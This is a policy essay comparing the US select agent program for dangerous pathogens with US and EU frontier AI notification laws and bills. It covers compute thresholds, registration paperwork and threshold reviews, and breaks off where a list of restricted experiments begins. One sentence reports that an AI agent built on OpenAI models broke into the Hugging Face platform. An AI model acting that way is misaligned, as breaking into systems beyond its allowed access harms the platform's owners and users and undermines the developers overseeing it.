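# The US select agent program as a precedent for frontier AI notification

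## Where the select agent program came from and which AI laws it is compared with

The Federal Select Agent Program is the US government's system for controlling who may hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. A university that wants to keep anthrax bacteria in a freezer must register with the program, have the FBI check the records of staff who will handle the bacteria, and report any theft, loss or release. Lawmakers in Washington and several states want to impose some of the same duties on the companies that train the most powerful AI models. Those companies would have to notify a government that a model exists and quickly report when something goes wrong. The AI laws are too new to have much of a record, but the select agent program has been running since 2003 and offers evidence about what such duties achieve, what they cost and where they fail.

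### What the program covers and how large it is

A select agent is a pathogen or toxin that the federal government lists because it could pose a severe threat to people, animals or plants. The list includes the organisms that cause anthrax, smallpox and foot-and-mouth disease, a bacterium that wilts crops (*Ralstonia solanacearum*), and the toxin ricin. Two agencies run the program. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) oversees agents that threaten human health, and the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), a branch of the Department of Agriculture, oversees those that threaten livestock and crops.

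The Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered entities at the end of 2024, according to its annual report. These are universities, companies, agencies and other bodies certified to possess, use or transfer select agents. The CDC was the main point of contact for 193 and APHIS for 37, while 50 held agents that involved both agencies. In total, 8,902 people were approved to handle select agents, or about 39 per entity. Turnover was low, with seven new registrations and three withdrawals during the year.

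The select agent program covers a small part of American biology, but it is legally unusual. Todd Kuiken, in the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024), described US oversight of the life sciences as a mixture of statute, agency guidance and self-governance. Most of it binds a laboratory only through the terms of a federal grant, so it generally doesn't apply to privately funded work. The program rests on the only overarching federal law on laboratory safety and security that carries enforceable penalties, and that law covers only listed agents. A private company working with an unlisted pathogen may therefore have no federal biosafety duty.

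### How the scope grew

Kuiken also observed that many of these rules followed specific events. The select agent rules fit that description closely, and the order in which Congress added them explains much of their structure.

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio laboratory technician with ties to white supremacist groups, ordered three vials of *Yersinia pestis*, the plague bacterium, from the American Type Culture Collection, a nonprofit supplier of reference microbes. He used the letterhead of a nonexistent laboratory. The supplier shipped the vials and became suspicious only when Harris called to ask why they were taking so long. Owning plague bacteria was not a crime, so prosecutors charged him over the false statements in his order, and he pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

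Congress responded the next year with section 511 of the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996, which told the Department of Health and Human Services to list dangerous agents and regulate their transfer. Under the CDC's rule, which took effect in April 1997, a laboratory that shipped or received a listed agent had to register and document each shipment. The rule fit the Harris case almost exactly, but it did not cover stocks that were never transferred. A laboratory that had kept a culture in its freezer since the 1970s and never shipped it did not have to file anything.

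The effect of that omission became clear in the autumn of 2001, when someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to news organizations and two senators. Five people died and 17 fell ill. Investigators soon identified the strain as Ames and wanted to know which laboratories had it. The CDC knew which facilities had registered to ship agents, but no federal office had a list of who possessed them, so the investigators had to compile one laboratory by laboratory.

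Congress first responded with the USA PATRIOT Act, which President George W. Bush signed in October 2001. The act made it a crime for a "restricted person" to possess a select agent. Restricted persons include people under indictment for a serious crime, fugitives and people unlawfully in the country. The ban was an incomplete control on access because it is hard to enforce when nobody knows who has the agents.

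The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of June 2002 extended federal control from transfer to possession and use. A companion title, the Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act, gave the Department of Agriculture matching powers over animal and plant pathogens. The act first gave anyone who possessed a listed human pathogen or toxin 90 days to notify the government. This one-time notification required no certificate or inspection. Registration, personnel checks and security requirements came later, in interim regulations that began to take effect in February 2003.

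That sequence matters for AI because a government can find out who holds something dangerous without committing itself to deciding who may hold it, although in 2002 Congress wanted both. Identifying the holders took a short statutory clause and three months, while controlling who could be one required new regulations, FBI checks and a corps of inspectors.

The last large change addressed the risk from people the program had already approved. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the Army's own biodefense laboratory, sent the 2001 anthrax letters. He died in 2008, before any trial. If the FBI was right, a register of holders would have helped the investigation but not prevented the attack. In July 2010, President Obama ordered the agencies to identify the select agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse. Regulations issued in October 2012 put those agents in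 a new category, Tier 1, and gave their holders extra duties, including continuing checks on staff reliability.

### The terms on the AI side

A frontier AI model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numbers called *model weights*, of which there can be hundreds of billions or more. The developer sets them through a *training run*, in which thousands of specialised chips process text and other data for weeks or months, gradually adjusting the weights to improve the model's outputs. The finished weights are a computer file, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model, so stealing the weights is the closest AI equivalent to stealing a vial of a select agent.

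*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training. A common estimate multiplies the number of weights by the number of data fragments (tokens) in the training set, and then by six:

training compute ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

A model with one trillion weights, all active at every step, and 17 trillion tokens of training data would therefore need about 10^26 operations, the usual legal threshold in the United States. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, defines a *frontier model* as a foundation model (a general-purpose model) trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the original run and any substantial modification afterwards.

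A developer could report a training run in advance because a run this large has to be planned. If 25,000 chips each performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, they would take about 116 days to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. A company does not do this by accident, since it must first rent or build a data center, budget for the electricity and draw up a schedule.

*Notification* means a duty to tell a government about a model, a training run or an incident, without needing its permission to proceed. Most of the select agent program is stricter than that and closer to licensing, because a laboratory needs a certificate before it can acquire a Tier 1 agent and prior approval for each transfer. Only the program's incident reports and the 90-day census of 2002 are notification in the strict sense.

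### The AI laws and bills

The US briefly had a reporting requirement that resembled that census. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to make companies report training runs above 10^26 operations, who held the resulting weights, and how they protected them. President Trump revoked the order on the day he returned to office, before Commerce had finished its rule requiring regular reports. States and the European Union have since gone further than Congress, which has passed none of the bills in the table.

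| Law or bill | Jurisdiction | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | US federal government | President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025 |
| AI Act | European Union | In force since August 2024; duties on general-purpose models apply since August 2025 |
| SB 53 | California | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| RAISE Act | New York | Law; takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
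| SB 315 | Illinois | Rep. Trahan's office lists it among state statutes |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), July version | US House | In committee since July 23, 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | US House | Rep. Trahan outlined it on November 19, 2026; formal introduction unconfirmed |
| SAFE AI Act | US House | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | US Senate | Sen. Schiff has announced it; no committee action reported |
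| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | US House | In committee; introduction on July 23, 2026 |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | US House | Pending since its introduction |
| Secure AI Development Act | US Senate | Pending since July 21, 2026 |

The date for New York comes from a note on the legal site Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026).

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June draft called the Great American AI Act. The bill-tracking service LegiScan, in its entry for the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), dates the bill's introduction to July 23 and lists bipartisan sponsors led by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, dates the introduction to June, possibly because of the earlier draft. The July version would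 require large developers to register with a new Commerce Department official and all frontier developers to report serious incidents. In return, it would stop states from imposing new duties of the same kind. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois measures as the targets of this restriction.

Preemption then strained the bill's coalition. Trahan's outline of November 19 would keep state laws that protect the public more and displace only weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Obernolte had not signed on to her changes as of the start of December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Two versions of the FRONTIER Act are therefore in circulation, the July version, which is still the formal bill, and Trahan's outline, and they would have opposite effects on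 SB 53 and similar state laws.

Its main rivals are newer and stricter. The same day that Trahan released her outline, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. They promised mandatory safety frameworks, incident reporting and "targeted emergency authority" to stop dangerous models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Senator Mark Warner has used the same short title for a separate proposal on model testing. The MONITOR Act comes from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat.

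*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act with the revised FRONTIER Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. The MONITOR Act is the closest of the three to the select agent program in legal form because it would require approval before release. However, a laboratory needs its certificate before it can have the pathogen, while a developer applying for release approval already has the model and any accompanying risk of theft or internal misuse.

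Two House bills from the summer are narrower. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would send incident reports to the Department of Homeland Security and let it order a slowdown or shutdown. Moran also sponsors the AI Incident Reporting Act, the bill closest to pure notification. Its stated purpose is to require certain model developers to submit reports to the Secretary of Commerce (Office of Rep. Moran, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, 2026). The reports would be protected from public disclosure, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the *AI Incident Reporting Act*. Disclosure is also a long-standing question for the select agent program. In the Senate, the Secure AI Development Act would improve the tracking of AI security and safety incidents, according to the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker entry, *Secure AI Development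 Act of 2026* (2026).

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to police it. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has privately circulated its own draft bill. According to Baker Botts's *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), developers would report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department, but the department could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington.

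The fate of these bills is unlikely to be settled soon. Democrats won both chambers in November, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate according to Lau and colleagues, and they take over in January. Bills that have not passed by January 3 lapse and must be reintroduced. Lieu, newly elected to his party's House leadership, wants his bill passed before then. President Trump remains in office and can veto legislation, so Crowell & Moring consider the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Even a law enacted quickly might take effect slowly. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would wait 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call the bill's biggest problem. Congress could instead follow the 2002 act by attaching a 90-day census of frontier developers to any of these bills and leaving the harder rules for later.

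Incidents are prompting AI legislation, as they did pathogen legislation. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Beyer cited "recent AI incidents" in presenting his. The Harris case shows that laws written in response to an incident can be too narrow. Congress fixed the defect that Harris had exposed but left possession unregulated for six more years.

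### Who has drawn the comparison

AI developers have already borrowed from pathogen oversight, but the best-known example draws on biosafety levels rather than the select agent program. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy that sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", with stricter precautions at each higher level, and described them as loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels. Those are four grades of laboratory containment, from open benches at level 1 to the most heavily protected rooms at level 4. According to the Congressional Research Service, they come from a guidance manual, and the institution doing the work decides which level applies after consulting the lead scientist. Anthropic therefore took its model from a part of biological oversight that laboratories largely govern for themselves, whereas the select agent program is backed by statutory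 penalties.

The sponsors of the current bills have not publicly cited the program as a precedent. Neither Trahan's summary of the July bill nor the statement from Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer mentions it. Kuiken's report suggests that Congress might assess how AI tools could change the risks of biological research, but that assessment would not show whether a register of laboratories is a good template for a register of models.

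The select agent program is a form of permission-based regulation. OpenAI advocated this approach for AI in 2023, calling for licences for powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* from CSIS, a Washington research institute. Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that licensing model development would concentrate power in the few organizations able to comply, and that governments should regulate uses instead. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticized the nonproliferation approach in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They doubted that governments could confine knowledge and capability that are already widespread, and warned that relying on a few approved holders makes defences brittle.

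These are serious objections to certificates and access controls for AI, but they are much weaker against notification, which lets developers proceed and excludes nobody from the field. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want better monitoring of AI's uses and failures. A critic who rejects the full select agent program as a precedent for AI could still accept the 90-day census and the incident reports, provided the government can say which models are covered and how it would use the information.

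## What brings a laboratory or an AI model under the rules

A duty to notify works only if people can tell whether it applies to them. The select agent program lists the agents it covers by name in a federal regulation, so a laboratory manager can check the label on a vial against the list. Coverage under AI laws depends on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model and, under several of them, also on the developer's revenue or spending.

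### How an agent gets on the list

The 2002 act requires the Secretary of Health and Human Services, in choosing human pathogens and toxins for the list, to consider:

- what exposure does to human health;
- how contagious the agent is and how it reaches people;
- whether drugs and vaccines against it exist and work;
- anything else the Secretary thinks appropriate, including the needs of children and other vulnerable people.

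The CDC does this work on the Secretary's behalf. In the Federal Register (2024), it listed the narrower factors it considers, such as the death rate among patients, the long-term effects on survivors and the burden an outbreak would place on hospitals. The statute doesn't set weights or a passing score, so officials and their scientific advisers must use judgment for each listing. APHIS makes similar judgments about threats to livestock and crops. The program calls agents that both agencies list "overlap agents", and if one agency drops such an agent, the other can keep it.

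President Obama's 2010 order bases Tier 1 status on both the risk of deliberate misuse and the potential for mass casualties or devastating harm to the economy, infrastructure or public confidence. Holders of Tier 1 agents must add security measures and an occupational health program, as well as the extra staff checks.

The CDC's most recent addition to Tier 1 was Nipah virus, which can pass from person to person and, by the CDC's estimate, kills between 40 and 100 percent of the people it infects. The CDC added it even though nine of the ten people who commented on the proposal opposed it, most of them because they saw no reason to single out Nipah among similarly dangerous viruses. The change cost laboratories almost nothing, since all eight registered for Nipah already held other Tier 1 agents.

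Ease of administration can also decide a listing. The CDC proposed moving the bacteria that produce botulinum toxin out of Tier 1, and after reading the comments it still agreed that they did not meet the Tier 1 standard. It kept them there because the toxin is in Tier 1, and laboratories would have struggled to apply one set of rules to the toxin and another to the bacteria. *HHS and USDA Select Agents and Toxins* (2025), the Federal Select Agent Program's official list, still marks both as Tier 1.

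### Small quantities and weakened strains

Toxins, unlike bacteria and viruses, cannot reproduce, so whether a listed toxin comes under the rules depends on the amount. The current regulation, in the eCFR (the government's online code of rules), exempts a toxin if the total under one principal investigator's control stays within a set limit, such as 1 milligram for botulinum neurotoxins or 1,000 milligrams for abrin, a plant poison. The December 2024 rule doubled the limit for conotoxins, which come from marine snails, to 200 milligrams. The Department of Homeland Security had modelled how much harm different amounts could do, and the CDC concluded that the old limit was inconsistent with the limits for comparable toxins.

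The program also leaves out dead organisms and agents still in their natural environment, such as uncollected anthrax spores in a pasture, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*. Laboratories can apply to exclude a weakened strain by submitting evidence that it no longer poses a significant threat. If the program agrees, it publishes the exclusion, and any laboratory can rely on it. The exclusion ends for anyone who restores the strain's ability to cause disease.

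Sometimes a laboratory does not know whether its material is regulated. Monkeypox virus has two main branches, and the program regulates only clade I. During the 2022 outbreak, many diagnostic tests could not distinguish the two, so the program told laboratories to treat virus of unknown type as a select agent. Diagnostic laboratories could still test patients without registering, provided they secured, destroyed and reported the positive samples, but a laboratory that wanted to keep virus of unknown type had to follow the select agent rules.

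### The two-year review and the removal of Brucella

The 2002 act requires the Secretary to review and republish the list at least every two years. In practice, changes take much longer. In March 2020, the CDC asked for comments on removing three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that cause brucellosis, a disease of cattle, pigs and other animals that people can catch. It received 335 replies, of which 325 favoured removing at least one of the species and two favoured keeping them. A federal advisory committee met seven times that year to consider the change. The CDC did not publish a formal proposal until January 2024, and the removal took effect on January 16, 2025, four years and ten months after the request for comments.

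APHIS reads the statute in a way that allows such delays. In its January 2024 proposal (available on govinfo), it wrote that it had *initiated* its review within two years of completing the previous one. On that reading, the law sets a deadline for starting a review but not for finishing it.

The case for removal was strong. Brucellosis rarely kills people or spreads between them, and antibiotics treat it. Livestock groups and state veterinarians complained that the rules slowed work on vaccines and better tests, and some commenters said the rules had discouraged scientists from entering the field. APHIS (2024) made the same argument about research when it announced the removal of five agents in all, including African horse sickness virus and a crop pathogen. The CDC conceded that it could not yet measure whether removal would make theft or accidental release more likely. It expected little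 change because laboratories would keep following the government's biosafety manual, although that manual is only guidance.

Removing *Brucella* had a small effect on the size of the program. Of the 236 entities registered in July 2024, 112 held at least one of the three removed species, but only three held nothing else on the list. The CDC put the government's net saving at $8,795.78. The larger benefit went to laboratories that had stayed out of *Brucella* research. The CDC estimated that registering for *Brucella* cost a newcomer about $29,000 and took 12 hours of work a week for eight months.

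### Organisms that nobody has listed

A list cannot cover an organism that nobody has named, or one that officials have considered and left off. One commenter on the 2024 rule asked why H2N2, the type of influenza that caused the 1957 pandemic, was not a select agent. The CDC replied that it would keep assessing the list and made no change. Another argued that a list no longer suits engineered and unknown pathogens, and that the program should regulate by risk. The CDC answered in the Federal Register that the statute requires it to keep a list, but that it might consider more tiers at the next review. It also acknowledged that new technology is making it easier to build dangerous agents synthetically.

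Officials can broaden a listing to some extent by changing the name. The 2024 rule replaced "Ebola virus" with the genus *Ebolavirus*, so a newly discovered virus falls under the rules once scientists classify it in that genus. A commenter wanted the CDC to also cover any strain similar enough to the genus, including artificial ones, but the CDC declined.

An alternative to listing organisms by name is to regulate by genetic sequence. In *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010), a National Research Council committee examined whether the government could predict from an organism's genome how dangerous it would be, and regulate on that basis. The committee concluded that such predictions were not feasible and would not be in the near future, because an organism's ability to cause disease depends on many genes acting together and on the host it infects. It saw more promise in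 using sequences only to decide whether an altered organism was close enough to a listed one to share its name. That would define each entry more precisely, but an organism unlike anything on the list would still fall outside the rules. The committee's conclusion about prediction is now 16 years old and should be reassessed.

Federal officials have defined at least one engineered threat partly by how it is made. SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes Covid-19, is not a select agent, but the original SARS virus is. In November 2021 the CDC listed hybrids of the two made by deliberately adding genetic material linked to the original virus's virulence. The listing took effect at once, and the CDC published its final rule, with its reasons, in March 2023. Officials can therefore act quickly when they want to, and removing *Brucella* took longer partly because it was never urgent.

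### A policy based on consequences

The White House went further in July 2026 for federally funded research. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) covers any biological agent, listed or not, and restricts work based on what it might produce. It names seven outcomes, such as making an agent more harmful or more transmissible, weakening the protection a vaccine gives, or recreating an extinct pathogen. The government will not fund a study that seeks one of these outcomes, achieves it or runs a substantial risk of it, if serious harm to society could follow. If such an outcome is only possible, an independent panel must review the study first.

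HHS's announcement, *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research*, presented this as an improvement on "a limited list of pathogens." The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), agreed that no number of lists could cover everything biology might produce. But the policy requires much more judgment from the people who must apply it. A study has the "potential" for a dangerous outcome if experts would generally expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood," and reasonable experts will disagree about what that means. Even some scientists who want tighter regulation feared that the vague wording would make the rules harder to follow, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

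The lead scientist, who wants the grant, makes the initial decision on whether the study is too dangerous to fund and must attest to it in writing. The policy's safeguards include random audits of up to a quarter of the attestations that report no problem, and a ban of up to five years on federal life sciences funding for violators. Institutions that receive federal life sciences funds must also report any such research they conduct with private money. A company that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to follow the policy, and the drafters acknowledged that stopping its work would require a new statute.

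The select agent rules remain in force alongside the U.S. Government policy, so a laboratory may now have to be assessed on both the materials it holds and the research it plans. No one can know yet how well the policy works, because institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up the required review committees.

### The AI triggers

AI laws have mostly avoided both lists and predictions of harm, and start instead with training compute.

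| Law or bill | Compute trigger | Financial test for heavier duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | None |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| FRONTIER Act, July version: "large" developer | More than 10^26 | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending |
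| FRONTIER Act, July version: "very large" developer | More than 10^26 | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending |

The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, ten times lower than the American one. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold has capabilities powerful enough to create "systemic risk," meaning risk of large-scale harm across the EU market. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. When it does, it can argue that its model is an exception and poses no such risk, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, based on factors such as its test results and number of business users.

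The US laws set a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations used in training. Biden's revoked executive order used the same threshold for most models but a much lower one, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The lower threshold was the closest any of these measures came to the select agent program's Tier 1, because it singled out a class of models for the harm they might do.

Tier 1 duties depend on the pathogen, so a small college with a vial of plague bacteria has the same extra duties as the Army. Under the financial tests in the July text of the FRONTIER Act, duties increase with the size of the company. A large developer must publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether it complies, and a very large one must also be assessed by a licensed outside body. A sensible reason for this is that compliance costs money, and big companies usually have more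 users and more capable models.

But the financial tests can exempt a developer whose model is as dangerous as a rival's. In the earlier example, 25,000 chips took 116 days to perform 10^26 operations, which is about 70 million chip-hours, or $140 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. A company could pay for that run and several failed experiments without approaching $1 billion in spending. The FRONTIER Act also counts a developer as large only if it meets both financial tests, so a start-up that has spent $5 billion of investors' money and sold almost nothing would not qualify. It would still have to report incidents as a frontier developer, but it would be exempt from the framework and the audit. Changing "and" to "or" in the definition would make it subject to both.

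### How long a compute threshold lasts

Suppose a developer trains a model with 500 billion weights, all active at every step, on 40 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

The model passes the US threshold by 20 percent and the European one twelvefold. A year later, however, a competitor might build an equally capable model with much less computation, thanks to better training methods and better data. If the compute required falls by a factor *r* each year, the time until it drops below a threshold *T* is:

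years = ln(1.2 × 10^26 / T) / ln(r)

Estimates of *r* vary widely. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell a little under threefold a year. The 95 percent confidence interval was five to 14 months, equivalent to annual rates of about 5.3 to 1.8. A sixfold rate is just above that range, but it is worth considering because the data end before developers made large gains by training models to reason at length.

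| Yearly fall in compute needed | Below 10^26 after | Below 10^25 after | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 4 months | 51 months | 3.7 × 10^25 |
| Threefold | 2 months | 27 months | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| Sixfold | 5 weeks | 17 months | 3.3 × 10^24 |

In this example, the US threshold soon stops covering the model, partly because the model started just above it. At the threefold rate, a model that needed 10^27 operations would take about two years to fall below 10^26. The slow end of the range may also be more realistic for small developers, so no single value of *r* is safe to write into a law. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues argued in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that most of the measured gains came from methods that help more as models get bigger, and that progress for small models had been far slower than earlier work implied.

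Even so, a fixed threshold keeps covering the largest new models, but over time developers can reproduce older capabilities with too little compute to reach it. A threshold of 10^26 operations can serve for years if the government mainly wants early notice of models more capable than any before them. It is less suitable if the government wants to know who holds a model capable of helping with a biological weapon, because that capability is no less dangerous when it takes less compute to produce.

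### Clarity, evasion and the case for a review

The select agent list is the clearest of these triggers for material that scientists have identified, because a laboratory can settle most disputes with a test that an inspector can repeat. Compute is almost as clear to the developer, but an outsider cannot determine the amount from the finished model and has to rely on the developer's records or on evidence about its chips and electricity. A consequence test like the one in the July research policy covers the widest range of cases but gives the least certainty about which ones qualify.

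A compute threshold also needs rules for what counts toward it. The July FRONTIER Act counts later modifications along with the original run, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by presenting one project as several separate runs. The act's definition does not mention compute used to produce the training data. A developer can use a large model to generate millions of worked answers and then train a smaller model on them, a technique called distillation. The smaller model may gain much of the larger one's skill while its own training stays below 10^26. The introductory text of the EU's act includes the generation of synthetic data in the total.

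A compute threshold needs regular review more than the select agent list does. Most entries on the list stay correct without maintenance because the organisms, such as anthrax bacteria, will be the same in ten years. A compute threshold becomes outdated even if every developer is honest, because better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. A developer who wants to evade the threshold may only need to wait for those methods, whereas deliberately evading the list usually takes the scientific skill to create or find an organism outside it.

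The FRONTIER Act requires a review of its thresholds at least every two years, but the official in charge may only raise them. The official must set thresholds that cover the models and developers presenting catastrophic risk and leave out the rest, taking into account advances in the efficiency of algorithms and hardware. Cheaper hardware may be a reason to raise the thresholds, because it lets more ordinary models cross them. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower them, which only Congress could do. The restriction assures small developers that the official will not later lower the thresholds to cover them, but it also prevents the review from correcting thresholds that have become too high, which is the error most likely to grow.

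A threshold that covers the capability 10^26 operations can produce today would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years if the compute needed falls threefold a year, and to 2.8 × 10^24 if it falls sixfold. If changing the threshold took as long as removing *Brucella* did, the compute needed would fall about 200-fold at the threefold rate before the new threshold took effect. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new threshold also could not apply until at least 180 days after publication. The European Commission has more discretion, as it can raise or lower its threshold. California's technology department must recommend changes to that state's definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

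Lowering a threshold also has drawbacks. Each reduction would bring in more developers, eventually including universities and small firms, and by then the capability might be so widespread that the government would learn little from another notification. Epoch AI, a research institute, had already counted more than 30 models above 10^25 operations by June 2025. Nearly half of all registered entities held *Brucella*, but the CDC removed the bacteria from the list because the disease was treatable and rarely fatal. An AI regulator could apply the same standard by releasing a class of models from the rules once tests showed that they posed little danger, however many developers had them. In urgent cases, it could name a dangerous model immediately and take comments before making the decision final, as happened with the SARS hybrids.

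## What laboratories file to register and what AI developers would file

A laboratory must get the government's permission, called registration, before it works with a select agent. eCFR's *Registration and related security risk assessments* prohibits anyone from possessing, using or transferring a select agent without a government certificate, apart from a few exemptions. AI notification would not require permission, but the laboratory's application is still a useful guide to what a notice might contain, because it covers what officials want to know about dangerous work before it starts.

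### From a first email to a certificate

Suppose a state university wants to test new antibiotics on plague bacteria. The instructions to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Application for Registration for Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents* list the steps it must follow. The university first emails the CDC its name and address, the agent it wants, a brief description of the work, and the name of its proposed Responsible Official, the person who will be accountable to the program for compliance. A program employee becomes the university's contact, opens an account for it on a secure website, and sends the official an identification number to use in the FBI's records check.

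The university then fills in the application, APHIS/CDC Form 1, which has seven sections. The first sections cover the institution, the agents, the people who will have access, the security arrangements and the rooms. In an edition that the CDC used until January 2024, applicants had to disclose any break-ins, threats or protests in the previous three years, and say whether anyone could log in to the building's security controls from home. They also had to attach a floor plan of each laboratory marking the freezers, sinks and air vents, and tell the program's inspectors where to park and which respirators to bring.

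In the last section, the university describes the work by submitting one or more *work objectives* for each lead scientist. A work objective links a scientist and an agent to particular rooms and a biosafety level, and describes the procedures the team expects to use over the next three years. The team must also estimate the largest quantity of the organism it will grow at one time. Work with animals, insects or altered genes requires extra attachments. The university cannot submit work objectives until the program has approved the lead scientist for access, and submitting them prompts the program to schedule an inspection.

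The Responsible Official signs for all of this and certifies that the university has written plans for security, biosafety and emergencies, that staff rehearse them at least once a year, and that the official has authority to bind the institution. According to a warning printed on the form, the institution can lose its registration and be fined up to $500,000 per violation for a false statement, which can also lead to up to five years in prison. If the official leaves, the university must notify the program immediately and can continue the work only if it appoints a replacement the program has approved.

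The CDC estimated that the form takes between 4 and 31 hours to complete. It estimated the total effort for a newcomer to *Brucella* at 12 hours a week for eight months, which comes to roughly 400 hours. Most of that time presumably goes into writing the plans and getting the laboratory ready for inspection.

Inspectors then visit to check the application against the laboratory. Once the university has corrected any problems and the program has closed the inspection, the university gets a permanent registration number and can request a shipment of plague bacteria. Its certificate lasts at most three years. The certificate covers one location, which can be a room or a group of buildings, and only the agents and activities listed. The university must follow the rules for every agent on its certificate, even agents it doesn't have.

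### How long applicants wait

The Federal Select Agent Program reviewed 15 new applications in 2024, most of them from earlier years.

| Year the program received the application | Under review in 2024 | Approved in 2024 | Withdrawn in 2024 | Still pending at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2022 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2023 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 2024 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 15 | 7 | 2 | 6 |

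The successful applicant from 2019 had waited at least four years for approval. The program's annual report does not give reasons for the delays. Applicants may have caused some of them, since an institution can apply while still building or repairing its laboratory. One of the three institutions that applied in 2024 received approval that same year, so the process can take less than a year.

Waits of this length would make a similar certificate for AI training very hard to operate. At the threefold yearly rate used earlier, the compute needed for a given capability would fall 81-fold in four years, and the model in the application would be obsolete long before anyone approved it. A notification system avoids this problem because the developer doesn't have to wait, but officials lose the chance to find weaknesses before the work begins, which laboratory inspections are meant to provide.

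### Amendments and renewals

The regulation requires a registered laboratory to get the program's approval before it hires a new lead scientist, opens another room or changes its research plan. The Responsible Official must submit the revised pages of Form 1, and the program may inspect the laboratory again before approving the change.

The program approved 960 amendments that needed its review in 2024, or about four for each registered entity. Changes to the research accounted for 83 percent of these, with 551 amendments modifying a work objective, 126 adding one and 117 removing one. Another 47 altered rooms, 46 replaced a Responsible Official and only eight changed an address. The website processes many routine updates automatically, such as new contact details or the removal of someone who has left.

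These numbers suggest that a register of what institutions are doing goes out of date much faster than a register of the institutions themselves. A government that recorded only each registered entity's name and address would have missed nearly all of the changes the program reviewed in 2024.

The certificate also expires after at most three years, and inspectors usually review the whole laboratory at renewal. If renewals were spread evenly, the 230 entities would produce about 77 a year. The program approved 21 in 2024, so the renewal dates are probably bunched in other years. An entity that wants to leave the program must prove that it has destroyed all its select agents or transferred them to another registered entity. From 2015 to 2024, 105 entities withdrew.

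### Restricted experiments

Some experiments need a separate approval on top of the certificate. eCFR's *Restricted experiments* bars anyone from conducting them, or possessing what they produce, without permission from the Secretary of Health and Human Services and compliance with the conditions attached. APHIS gives the corresponding approvals for animal and plant agents. The program's annual report describes three kinds:

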